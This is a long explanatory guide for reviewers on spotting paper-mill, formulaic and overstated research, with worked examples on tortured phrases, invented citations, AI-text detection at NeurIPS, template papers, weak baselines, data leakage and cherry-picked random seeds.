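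Editors have some evidence that readers lack. *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*, by Abalkina and Kleiner, examines a sample of papers from Tanu.pro, one of Europe's largest mills, which creates a new email address for each submission. The country in the address often differs from the country where the author supposedly works. Editors can also see whether authors were added or removed during review. A computing journal recently retracted 13 papers, four of them by a former editor-in-chief, over suspicious changes of authorship and irrelevant citations, according to Retraction Watch's *Computing journal retracts 13 papers, including four from past EIC* (2026). When there is a preprint, readers can roughly check for such changes by comparing its author list with the published one. Late additions are often innocent, since reviewers may ask for experiments that require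 another person's help, but the authors should be able to say what the new person did.

### Read for tortured phrases

A *tortured phrase* is the nonsense that results when the words of a standard technical term are replaced with synonyms. It usually appears when someone copies another person's text and runs it through paraphrasing software to evade a plagiarism checker. The software replaces each word separately, so "random forest", the name of a method, becomes "arbitrary backwoods", "artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness" and "breast cancer" becomes "bosom peril". For Better Science found "profound learning" and "machines getting to know" in IEEE papers, which anyone in the field can translate back at once.

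Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, works with the Problematic Paper Screener, which searches published papers for known phrases of this kind. People then read the flagged papers and post what they find on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. The Screener misses new phrases until a reader reports them.

*Year after year* (2024) counted 3,848 conference papers, published between 2008 and 2023, that each contained at least five tortured phrases. Requiring five is sensible because one odd term could easily come from a poor translation. At one IEEE conference in 2022, 44 papers, or 17% of the proceedings, met this threshold. The most at any conference of the ACM, the other large computing society, was four. Such papers appeared in two or more years at 172 conference series, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the pattern.

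Papers containing these phrases often have worse problems. Kendra Albert, who teaches law at Harvard and has worked with Cabanac, examined a supposed survey of machine learning for detecting lung cancer. Retraction Watch reports that its abstract was incoherent and that it cited many papers about detecting epilepsy from brain signals, several of which were described as being about lung cancer. Albert told IEEE that no reasonable review process should have accepted the paper, but that not every paper the Screener flags involves misconduct.

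Publishers act on this evidence. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that IOP Publishing recently retracted nearly 100 papers from three conference proceedings, one of which referred to "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes". These phrases presumably replaced "smart grids" and "smart homes".

Several tortured phrases in one paper are very good evidence that its authors copied text and tried to hide it. They are only moderate evidence that the results are fake, although someone who copied the text may well have copied the numbers too. They don't show that anybody bought the paper. The check is becoming less useful for new work, because a language model can paraphrase copied text without garbling the technical terms.

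Computing had an earlier version of this problem. In 2005, three MIT students released SCIgen, a program that fills sentence templates with random jargon to produce meaningless papers that look like computer science. A conference accepted one of the papers. The students meant to mock conferences with low standards, but other people used the program in earnest, and in 2014 Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 nonsense papers from their collections. Anyone who read a paragraph of a SCIgen paper would have noticed it was nonsense, so these papers are better evidence of poor reviewing than of how hard fakes are to detect.

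### Check that the references exist and belong

A reader can check a sample of a paper's references in a few minutes without special knowledge. This involves searching for the titles of about ten references, including those that support the paper's main claims, and comparing the listed authors, year and venue with the real record. An invented title may carry another paper's identifier, so a working link is not enough.

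A wrong page number or misspelled name in a reference usually means carelessness. If no trace of the cited work exists, a language model probably made it up. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article* (2025) describes a paper that criticised PubPeer as open to misuse and cited an article as the work of Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, who had not written it.

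*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) automated the search for four conferences on high-performance computing. It found no papers with untraceable references in the 2021 proceedings, but some at every conference in 2025. None of the authors had disclosed using AI to produce citations. The 2021 result suggests that people seldom cite a nonexistent work by mistake.

A reviewer who finds an invented reference has good reason to check the rest of the paper more carefully, although the reference does not prove that the experiments are fake. Finding no invented references may soon mean very little, because AI systems that can search the web can also check their own references. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for late November had the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past".

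Checking whether real references belong in the paper takes longer. A reader can open a few of them and see whether they support the sentences that cite them. If they are about something else, it helps to check whether the same name keeps coming up, since mills also sell citations. But the person who benefits may not be responsible. *Fake authors, real citations*, in The Scientist, describes a set of plagiarised preprints that seem designed to raise certain people's citation counts. Nobody knows who uploaded them. The researchers who gained most deny any involvement and say they reported the articles to publishers themselves.

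Irrelevant references also have more ordinary explanations. A reviewer may have demanded citations to their own work, or the authors may have copied a reference list from an earlier paper without reading any of the works listed.

### Ask for the data and code

The checks so far mostly concern the text and the author list. Checking whether an experiment happened requires looking at what it left behind. This is easier in computing than in most sciences because a computing experiment normally leaves files.

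A reviewer might ask the phone-model team from earlier for the code, the settings, the training logs and the model's answer to each question in the benchmark. The answers are especially useful because anyone can use them to recompute the score of 82 in seconds. If the team doesn't have them, it should be able to explain where the score came from.

Specific questions work better than a general request for openness. Useful ones include which machine the training ran on, how long it ran, and which settings the team tried and gave up on. Somebody who did the work can usually give rough answers from memory, unlike a person who paid to be listed as third author.

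Simple arithmetic can sometimes expose a problem without waiting for a reply. If a paper reports the accuracy of one model in one run on 50 test images, the figure must be a multiple of 2%, because each image is either right or wrong, so 93.7% is impossible. The authors may have averaged several runs and forgotten to say so, which is a good reason to ask before accusing them of anything.

Failure to share data is weaker evidence than it seems. Hospitals and companies often forbid researchers to share it, students leave and take their files with them, and busy people ignore emails. A total absence of records is more worrying, particularly for a recent paper, though the authors may just be disorganised.

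Files don't guarantee honesty either. An AI agent that can write a paper can also write plausible logs, and code that runs today may not be the code that produced the results. Records that someone else holds, such as a project's dated history on a code-hosting website or a bill for rented computers, are harder to fake. Genuine files show that the experiment took place, but its conclusion may still be wrong.

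### What AI-text detectors can and cannot show

AI-text detectors estimate within seconds whether a language model wrote a passage, but they do not measure whether its claims are true and cannot establish whether an experiment happened.

The best-documented recent case comes from the position-paper track of NeurIPS 2026, which takes papers that argue for a view. Its chairs allowed AI for copy-editing but required people to write the papers themselves. They enforced this with Pangram, a commercial detector (NeurIPS, 2026). Pangram normally divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags windows with a probability above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if a person wrote some of it.

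With these settings, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100%. The chairs found this surprisingly high and ran some tests. None of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, reached 50%. The chairs then shortened the windows to about 100 words, so that a little AI text would not cause a whole page to be flagged, and the share of submissions scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. More AI writing also went undetected with the shorter windows. All ten papers that ChatGPT had written from scratch scored 100% with the normal windows, but only seven reached 90% with the shorter ones.

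The chairs also took a 100-word passage from each of ten human-written papers and had a language model edit or rewrite it in various ways. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden edits and none of the permitted ones. The chairs then set the following rules.

| Score | Further condition | Result | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several single-author submissions, at least one of them above this score, or another desk rejection | Rejected | 79 |
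| 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Authors must supply evidence or face rejection | 123 |

The 178 papers in the first three rows made up 18.4% of submissions, and their authors had no ordinary right of appeal. For the other 123 papers, authors could submit a version history to show what they had written before using AI and that the AI had added nothing of substance.

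Pangram's reported error rates are very low. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026) gives about 1 false positive in 10,000 from the company's own audits, and close to zero on longer passages in an external one. The NeurIPS chairs cite a rate below 0.1%, which would mean about one wrongly flagged paper among their 969 submissions. But the risk is higher for people who wrote their own paper and then had AI polish it, as the rules allowed. The chairs tested this on ten passages and found no errors, which is compatible with a true error rate as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. A paper is flagged only if many of its windows are, which gives some protection, but less than it might seem because authors tend to polish every page in the same way.

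One author whose paper the chairs rejected ran Pangram on the chairs' own papers and got scores between 24% and 69%, according to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*. The scores are embarrassing but hard to interpret, because the chairs may have used AI on those papers, which would be no offence if the venue allowed it, or the detector may have been wrong. None of the scores would have led to rejection under the first two rules, but the highest could have under the third.

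Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* reports complaints that the detector is a closed system and the reasoning circular. The third rule does look circular. Suppose an author used no AI and truthfully says so, but the detector wrongly scores the paper at 55%. The chairs reject the paper, treating the score as evidence that the declaration is a lie. A paper with the same score stays in if its author admits to some AI editing. The rule is therefore harshest on honest authors who used no AI, the people a false positive would hurt most, although it affected only 22 papers.

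The chairs were probably right about most of the papers they rejected. Scores of 100% were absent in 2022, and in this track they rose from 8.2% of submissions in 2025 to 28.2% in 2026. False alarms on unaided writing could hardly explain that increase. The evidence is much weaker for deciding whether a particular author only had help with editing or had the prose written for them. None of it is evidence about fraud, since the chairs were enforcing a rule about who writes the prose and did not claim that the papers were bought or their contents false.

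### Why a flag only starts an inquiry

Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 submissions, of which 2% are bought. That share is in line with publishers' estimate, cited by Popular Science, that about 2% of submissions at most journals are likely to be fake. The publisher's screening tool catches 80% of bought papers and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

The tool flags 160 of the 200 bought papers and wrongly flags 196 of the 9,800 others. Only 45% of the 356 flagged papers are bought, so a publisher that rejected all of them would punish more innocent groups of authors than guilty ones.

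Even with a small error rate, the tool wrongly flags many papers because innocent papers are so much more common than papermill papers. The share of flagged papers that are innocent therefore depends heavily on where the tool is used.

| Share of submissions that are bought | Bought papers flagged | Other papers flagged | Chance that a flagged paper is bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 5 | 200 | 2% |
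| 2% | 160 | 196 | 45% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 160 | 91% |

The top row uses IEEE's figure for the share of its conference papers covered by the October retractions, and the bottom row uses a share close to that of the worst individual conferences. A flag that means almost nothing across all of IEEE would be strong evidence at one of those conferences.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. The 2% case starts at odds of 2 to 98. A flag multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.02 = 40, which gives 80 to 98, the same 45% as before. If the reviewer then finds a pattern in the authors' earlier work that turns up in half of bought papers and 5% of others, this multiplies the odds by 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, to 800 to 98, or 89%. Two signs with the same cause provide less evidence. Tortured phrases and irrelevant references can both come from copying a single old paper, so finding the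 second after the first adds little.

A reviewer with serious doubts should send the details to the editor or area chair, who can question the authors. The authors may have a good answer, so it is best to avoid public accusations at this stage, for the reasons in the table. A publisher can investigate further than a reviewer but cannot easily find out who paid whom. According to 李, Luigi Longobardi, who is responsible for publishing ethics at IEEE, told Science that the universities and funders of the people on Abalkina's list should help investigate the authorship of their papers.

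## Judging whether a genuine paper adds anything new

Many formulaic papers would pass every check described so far, because their authors ran the experiments, wrote the text and cited real work. Judging whether readers learn anything from them takes some knowledge of the field, though less than one might expect, because a template is fairly easy to recognise after seeing a few papers made from it.

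### How to spot a template

It helps to start by writing the paper's main claim in one plain sentence and then underlining every part that the authors could have swapped for something similar without rewriting the rest. For the invented leaf-disease paper in the first section, the sentence would be "network B recognises diseased leaves in these photographs slightly better than network A". The underlining would cover both networks, the leaves and the photographs, so almost nothing would remain except "slightly better than".

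The next step is to search for sibling papers, which make the same claim with one part changed. Searching for the words they share, without the part that changes, usually finds them. Two or three siblings are normal for any active topic, but thirty with the same tables in the same order suggest a template. Submission dates also matter, since groups that submitted at about the same time may not have known of each other.

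Finally, a reader can ask which result would have surprised an expert, and what the authors would have done if they had found the opposite of what they reported. If network B had done slightly worse, the student would probably have tried network C. Readers learn very little from a paper if experts already expected its result and the authors would not have published the opposite one.

A template can produce many papers because its swappable parts can be combined in many ways. If a model has 10 versions and there are 200 public datasets, there are 2,000 possible papers that apply one version to one dataset. If each combination takes three hours of training on a graphics card that rents for $2 an hour, one team could run all 2,000 for $12,000 and publish the results as a single paper. That paper would be much more useful than 2,000 separate ones because readers could see which version suits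 which sort of data. Publishing the results separately also misleads readers. If versions 9 and 10 are equally good, version 10 will score higher by chance on about 100 of the 200 datasets, and authors can present each of those results as an improvement without reporting the other 100.

### A new version of YOLO on another dataset

YOLO (short for "you only look once") is a family of object detectors, programs that draw labelled boxes around objects in an image. Several groups have released numbered versions, and free software lets a student retrain one on new photographs with very little code. The usual score is *mean average precision*, which is higher when a detector finds the right objects and places the boxes accurately.

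A typical paper, invented here as an example, presents a model that detects safety helmets on building sites. The authors take a recent version of YOLO, add a component from somebody else's paper and give the combination a new name. They train it on public photographs, and the score rises from 91.2 to 92.6. One table compares the new model with older versions of YOLO, and another gives the score with each component removed.

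The helmets could just as well be pineapples or potholes. An engineer who needs a helmet detector gains little from the paper, because they would have to retrain the detector on pictures from their own cameras anyway. The authors may also have tried a dozen components and reported the one that worked, in which case much of the 1.4-point gain could be luck. (The older versions may also be weak baselines, a problem for the next section.)

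The same authors could write a much better paper by testing their detector at a building site that is not in the training data. Suppose it misses 4% of bare heads in the public photographs but 30% at the new site, mostly at dusk. Anyone thinking of installing such a system would want to know that, and other researchers would have a specific problem to work on. If the authors label the new photographs carefully and release them, the photographs could be more useful than the detector.

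### Optimisation algorithms with animal names

A *metaheuristic* is a general strategy for finding a good solution to a problem with too many possible solutions to check, such as planning delivery routes. Some well-known ones borrow from nature. *Metaheuristics* (Sörensen, 2013) credits the early examples with useful ideas. Simulated annealing, which imitates the slow cooling of metal, contributed the idea of sometimes accepting a worse solution to escape a dead end. The paper criticises the many later methods that imitate bats, frogs, water drops or jazz musicians for mostly renaming old ideas.

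In the jazz method, harmony search, a solution is a "harmony", each number in it is a "note", and the current set of solutions is the "harmony memory". Sörensen describes how Weyland showed in 2010 that, without this vocabulary, harmony search is a special case of a method from 1973. The creator of harmony search replied that he had searched Wikipedia for the older method's structure and could not find it. Google Scholar returned just over 500 results for "harmony search" in 2010 and almost 3,000 two years later, so the criticism does not seem to have deterred many people.

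Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022) broke six highly cited algorithms down into their components in the same way in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*. They do not object to animal metaphors as such, since Dorigo invented a successful algorithm that imitates ants. Their clearest case is the bat algorithm, which Yang (2010) presented in *A New Metaheuristic Bat-Inspired Algorithm* as a new method inspired by echolocation that "seems much superior to other algorithms".

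The older method is *particle swarm optimisation*, which dates from 1995. It keeps a swarm of candidate solutions, each with a position x and a velocity v. In its standard form, the new values x′ and v′ are

x′ = x + v′

v′ = ωv + φ₁a(p − x) + φ₂b(g − x)

where p is the best position this candidate has found, g is the best position any candidate has found (if they all share information), and a and b are random numbers between 0 and 1. The constant ω sets how far a candidate keeps going in its old direction. The other two constants, φ₁ and φ₂, set how strongly p and g attract it.

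The bat algorithm has the same rule for position. Its rule for velocity is

v′ = v + d(g − x)

where d is a random number between a lower and an upper limit. Setting ω = 1 and φ₁ = 0 in the particle swarm rule gives

v′ = v + φ₂b(g − x)

This is the bat rule with limits of 0 and φ₂. For example, if a candidate is at position 10 with velocity 1, the best position is 4 and the random factor is 0.5, both rules give a new velocity of 1 + 0.5 × (4 − 10) = −2 and a new position of 8.

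The bat algorithm also sometimes tries a random point near g and accepts it with a probability that falls over time. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues trace this to simulated annealing. The match is looser here because simulated annealing accepts some worse solutions, while the bat algorithm accepts only better ones and occasionally rejects even those. This difference is real, but it hardly amounts to a new principle of optimisation.

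Camacho-Villalón and colleagues found no new ideas in the other five algorithms either. The whale algorithm combines the grey wolf and moth-flame algorithms, which one of its authors had already published. It describes a whale's spiral of bubbles with the same equation he had used for a moth circling a lamp. By June 2022 the six original papers together had nearly 28,000 citations on Google Scholar, so a high citation count is poor evidence that a method is new.

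Fister, Hozjan and colleagues (2026), in *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics*, object that such critiques compare formulas instead of how the algorithms behave when run. They call two algorithms equivalent only if their results, and the paths their candidates take, differ by less than 1% on a measure of similarity. They searched for settings that would make one algorithm behave like another, and such settings were hard to find even on a simple test problem. This is decent evidence that the algorithms are not interchangeable in practice, but it doesn't show that they contain new ideas, because changing the settings of a single algorithm can also change its behaviour by more than 1%. Fister and colleagues say that they are not defending the flood of new metaphors.

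An algorithm with no new ideas could still be worth having if it worked unusually well, but good scores are weak evidence of this when the test problems are easy. Sörensen describes a review of metaheuristics for designing water networks, the most complicated of which took almost seven pages to explain. All of them did very well on the three or four small problems they were tested on, but none beat a simple method that can be explained in one paragraph.

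Sörensen wants authors to describe a new method in ordinary optimisation terms and to say which of its components already exist. A reviewer can request this in one sentence, and authors with a new idea should find it easy to provide.

### One factor and one disease from a health survey

The best-measured template comes from health research. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) aims to interview and examine about 10,000 people in the United States every two years, and anyone can download the data. The latest survey has over 700 variables. A typical paper reports that one of them, such as vitamin D level, is associated with one condition, such as depression.

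Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched two publication databases for titles that combined "NHANES" with words such as "association" and "cross-sectional". Two of the team screened the results and kept the 341 studies that linked a single factor to a health condition. About four of these appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The search was deliberately narrow, so it probably missed many similar papers.

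Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers, each of which reported a statistically significant result. The usual threshold for significance, p < 0.05, lets through one result in 20 when there is nothing to find, so anyone who tests many factors needs a stricter one. None of these papers applied a stricter threshold, since each looked at only one factor. Suchak and colleagues therefore treated the 28 results as one large study and used a standard correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts each one roughly as follows:

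corrected p = p × n × c / rank

Here n is the number of results, and c = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 3.93 when n is 28. For example, a paper on muscle mass reported p = 0.008, which ties for 14th and 15th place and so counts as rank 15. The corrected value is 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 / 15 = 0.059, so the result is no longer significant. Only 13 of the 28 results remained significant after correction.

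This is good evidence that many of the findings are fragile, but a finding that loses significance may still be true. Suchak and colleagues concede that the right value of n is debatable. If other researchers tested further factors, found nothing and did not publish, the correction is too lenient. Suchak's team does not claim that any particular paper came from a mill, and considers many of the associations that remain significant interesting.

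Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, listed 217 factors and 162 conditions and found 3,465 NHANES papers since 2021 whose titles contained one of each. Of these, 411 studied the same factor and condition in the same national population as at least one other paper, with only minor differences such as the years covered. Three pairs of factor and condition had six papers each. Authors submitted many of the overlapping papers at nearly the same time, so some probably didn't know about the others' work, but journals also accepted papers submitted after an overlapping one had appeared. On 29 occasions, *Frontiers in Nutrition* published a paper on a pair it had already covered.

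Those two lists allow 217 × 162 = 35,154 pairs. Even if no factor were related to any condition, about 1,758 pairs would reach p < 0.05 by chance. Authors can also choose which years to include, and ten two-year surveys contain 55 different runs of consecutive surveys. Suchak and colleagues found two papers that linked the same measure of inflammation to diabetes. One used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data were available from 1999 to 2020. There may have been good reasons for these choices, but authors should give them.

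Plagiarism software will not reliably find siblings. Maupin and colleagues used language models to rewrite published papers on three of the most popular pairs, which took about two hours per paper. A leading plagiarism checker found no single source that matched more than 5% of the text, which is the usual warning level. Searching for a paper's claim is therefore better than searching for its wording.

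Sibling papers can also make a weak finding look well established. One careful study of NHANES data found that the link between low vitamin D and depression disappeared after accounting for diet quality and access to food. Maupin and colleagues found three simpler papers that reported the link. Those three had 30 citations, while the careful study had 2.

People use other datasets besides NHANES in this way. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) checked 36 health datasets and found nine, including NHANES, with more papers than past trends predicted and increasingly similar titles. Some of this growth may have good causes, such as the release of new data. The paper describes the template as a title with blanks, "the association of A with B in population C", and suggests that researchers could treat all such results as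 effectively already available online and therefore not worth publishing. That seems sensible for a study that only reports an association, but it would be a mistake to apply it to one that explains why the association exists.

### Surveys that repeat one another

A survey paper reviews other people's work on a topic, and language models can now draft one in minutes. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) compares the influx of these surveys to an attack that overwhelms a website with requests. The team collected 10,063 computing papers posted on arXiv between 2020 and 2024 with words like "survey" or "review" in their titles. The number rose every year, and faster from about 2022. The average score from an AI-text detector also rose after 2022, but this is only moderate evidence that AI wrote the surveys, because researchers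 may have used AI just to improve their English.

The evidence that many surveys are redundant is stronger. Lin and colleagues found more than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software, that appeared within about a month. They also compared the reference lists of ten recent surveys on one machine-learning topic and found that any two shared 60–70% of their references on average. Careful authors covering the same narrow topic would also cite many of the same papers, so the overlap is weak evidence of who wrote the surveys. But if two surveys cite 150 papers each and share 65% of them, someone who has read the first will find only about 50 new references in the second.

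The one-sentence test works well on surveys. "This paper reviews work on vision transformers" (a type of image-recognition network) names a topic but makes no claim. A useful survey might claim that two groups of papers report conflicting results because they measure different things, or that the methods fall into groups nobody had noticed. Lin and colleagues found several suspected AI-written surveys of vision transformers that all divided the field into similar sections, such as architectures and applications. An expert might have grouped the methods by how they save computation. If a survey's headings would suit almost any other topic, its author has probably not organised the material in a useful way.

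ArXiv has since tightened its rules on computing surveys. Lin and colleagues would like each field to keep a shared survey up to date. This would suit fast-moving topics, but volunteers may be hard to find because updating a shared document does not add a paper to anyone's CV.

### When a small step is worth publishing

Most good research makes small advances, and an editor who rejects everything that looks formulaic will reject some of it. Ide and Nakayama (2026) worry about this in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*. The publishers PLOS and Frontiers have stopped considering studies that rely only on NHANES unless the authors add further data or experiments. At *PLOS ONE*, the rejection rate for such papers rose from 40% to 94%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the additional rejected papers were worth publishing.

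PLOS still considers studies of open health data sets important for estimating how common a condition is and for suggesting hypotheses, if they are rigorous. Rumi Chunara, whose own research sometimes uses public data, considers the publishers' policies reasonable, according to NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*. Ide and Nakayama warn editors not to mistake inexperience for bad intent, which is good advice for reviewers too.

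Replications follow somebody else's method, so they can look like templates, but they are often worth more than another new method. For example, the rebuilt version of Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, described earlier, uncovered a coding error in a well-known paper. Testing an old method in a new setting is also useful when there is some reason to think it might fail there.

The size of a gain is a poor guide to its importance. An improvement of 0.1% would matter a lot if experts had good reason to think that no improvement was possible, because they would have to give up that belief. The helmet paper's gain of 1.4 points looks much larger, but would not change what anyone believes. The share of the work done by AI is also a poor guide. In the invented example from the first section, AI agents found the wrong answers in the test set and wrote the paper, and the result still changed the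 ranking of the leading models.

Researchers who do a useful small study usually have a reason for making that particular change. They can name a belief or decision that depends on the result, and they would report the result whichever way it came out. The same tools and data can produce a useful paper or one that adds nothing new, as these invented examples show.

| Type of paper | From a template | A small step worth publishing |
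|---|---|---|
| Object detector | A new version scores 1.4 points higher on public photographs of helmets | The detector fails on a new building site, and the authors work out when and why |
| Optimisation algorithm | A known rule gets an animal's name and does well on four easy problems | The authors remove the parts of a popular algorithm one at a time and find that only two of them matter |
| Health survey | One factor has an association with one disease | The association disappears after accounting for income, or turns up again in another country's data |
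| Survey paper | A summary of 150 papers under standard headings | An explanation of why two groups of papers reach opposite conclusions |

### What reviewers should ask

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has unusually clear criteria. Under its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, acceptance depends on whether accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports the claims, and whether at least some of the journal's readers would want to know the findings. TMLR should accept papers that meet both criteria, even if their significance is modest. It rejects papers that wrongly claim to be new or that merely re-implement an idea somebody has already reproduced.

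A paper like Yang's would probably fail because of its claim to novelty, even if all its experiments were correct. The helmet paper is harder to judge. Its evidence may well support its claim, and it might interest some readers. But under the journal's criteria, a paper that applies a known method should show what that method does well or badly, and only the version with the new building site clearly does that.

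TMLR judges importance separately, by awarding certifications to a minority of the papers it accepts. This is sensible because researchers can publish honest but modest work without exaggerating it. But a hiring committee should not take a TMLR acceptance alone as a sign that the work is important.

PLOS requires more of papers that use public health databases than TMLR requires of its submissions. It expects a legitimate research question and warns against "salami slicing", dividing closely related results among several papers to get more publications. TMLR's question about readers' interest is less effective against templates, because reviewers answer it for one paper at a time. Each of the 2,000 possible papers on one model might interest somebody, though nobody would want to read them all. Reviewers could ask whether a reader who already knew the other papers from the same template would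 still be interested in this one.

A reviewer who thinks a paper adds nothing new should say so and name two or three of the papers it closely resembles. For NHANES studies, Suchak and colleagues provide a paragraph that reviewers can use to recommend rejection. In it, they object to authors using identical methods and "only changing the dependent and independent variable between each paper". They also write that many such studies come from papermills, but reviewers would do better to leave that part out, because they will rarely know whether it is true of the paper they are reviewing.

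## Testing whether a result would hold up

A paper can be honest and new and still report a gain that disappears when someone repeats the experiment more carefully. The phone-model team from the first section scored 82 against a baseline's 79, and none of the checks so far would show whether that three-point gain is real. Reviewers can find most false gains by asking about the baseline, the test data, the seeds, the variants the authors tried and the code.

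### Is the baseline strong, and did it get equal tuning?

Nearly every method has settings that researchers must choose, such as how fast a network learns, and its score can depend heavily on them. Authors have much more reason to spend time tuning their own method than a competing one. Suppose the phone team tried 50 combinations of settings for its own model but ran the baseline with its default settings. If trying 50 combinations would have raised the baseline's score from 79 to 81.5, then tuning accounts for 2.5 points of the three-point gain and the new idea for only half a point.

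The best-known audit of this problem concerns recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or films. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences. They asked the authors for any missing code and data, waited 30 days, and could reproduce only seven of the methods. They compared these with simple older methods, such as recommending whatever similar users liked, and tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple method. Simple methods often beat six of the seven, and the seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

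One test was whether a program's top five suggestions included an item the user had actually chosen. On one dataset, a neural method from 2018 did this for 42% of users, compared with 54% when everyone was simply shown the most popular items. The original paper did not include this comparison. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

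Weak baselines also spread from paper to paper. Once a neural method has beaten a badly tuned rival, later authors may compare their work only with that neural method. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) found much the same habit in papers on a newer family of recommenders. Most of the baselines in those papers were recent neural models, and few of the papers included the older methods that had done well in 2019.

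Image researchers had a similar surprise in metric learning, which trains networks to judge how alike two images are. Papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), by Musgrave and colleagues, compared old and new methods under equal conditions and found that the improvement was marginal at best.

The largest false gains come from physics. Standard programs for simulating fluids divide space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Neural networks are meant to give a rough answer much faster. Suppose a network gets within 1% of the right answer in one second, and the standard program can do the same in half a second on a coarse grid. The network takes twice as long, but it looks 100 times faster if it is compared with the standard program on a fine grid, which takes 100 seconds and is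 almost exact.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked for this mistake and for the use of an inefficient standard program. Of 76 articles that reported beating a standard method, 60 contained at least one of the two mistakes. They repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. One claimed thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold, another became a tenfold slowdown, and a method reported as 12 times faster was at least 35 times slower.

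Articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains, so a very large gain is a good reason to check the baseline more closely. A reviewer can ask why this baseline is the best available and how many settings the authors tried for each method.

### Is the test data clean?

*Data leakage* occurs when information from the test data, or information that wouldn't be available in real use, reaches the model and inflates its score. This can easily happen by accident. Suppose a collection has several photographs of each leaf, and a student shuffles them all before setting some aside for testing. If half of the test photographs show leaves that also appear in the training data, and the model gets 98% of those right and 80% of the others, the student will report 89%, but a farmer with new leaves will get 80%. Comparing two networks on the same split is also unreliable, because the one that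 memorises more will look better.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists 294 papers in 17 fields that published reports had found to be affected by leakage. The updated list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one of computer security found them in 22 of 30. The list includes only reviews that found errors, so it can't show what share of all papers has leakage.

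Some of the affected papers never separated training data from test data. Others gave the model information that effectively revealed the answer, like predicting who has high blood pressure from a list of who takes tablets for it. A test set can also differ from the cases the paper makes claims about.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on predicting civil wars. Four papers reported that complex machine-learning models clearly beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, but all four had leakage. In one, the authors had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. Princeton University notes that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone. A reviewer therefore needs the code, or at least an account of what the authors did to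 the data before they separated the test set.

A useful check on a language model's result is to run the model on a test created after it was developed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) did this with AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A model called LIMR scored 30.7% on the 2024 questions, ten points above the base model it was built from. On the 2025 questions it scored 7.8%, slightly below the base model's 8.7%. The developers may have trained on something close to the 2024 questions or kept whichever version did best on them, and the scores can't show which. LIMR kept a large lead on some other tests, so the training did bring some improvement.

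### How many seeds did the authors run?

A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the training examples. Training the same model with a different seed gives a slightly different score. This is harmless if authors report an average, but if they run their own method with several seeds and report only the best score, the method looks better than it is.

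Suppose a new method is no better than its baseline. Both average 80 points, and their scores vary between seeds in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The authors run the baseline once and their own method ten times, then report the best of the ten. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is

1.54 × 0.5 = 0.77 points

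If a new method is no better than the baseline, but the best of its ten runs is compared with a single baseline run, it will still probably appear to be an improvement. Each of the 11 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the new method will come out ahead ten times out of 11.

| Runs of the new method | Expected false gain over one baseline run | Chance that the new method looks better |
|---|---|---|
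| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 91% |
| 50 | 1.12 | 98% |

If random seeds matter this much in the leaf-disease paper, the student could get about the same 0.3-point gain by taking the better of two runs. The phone team's three-point gain is far too large to explain this way, so a weak baseline or leakage would be a more likely explanation.

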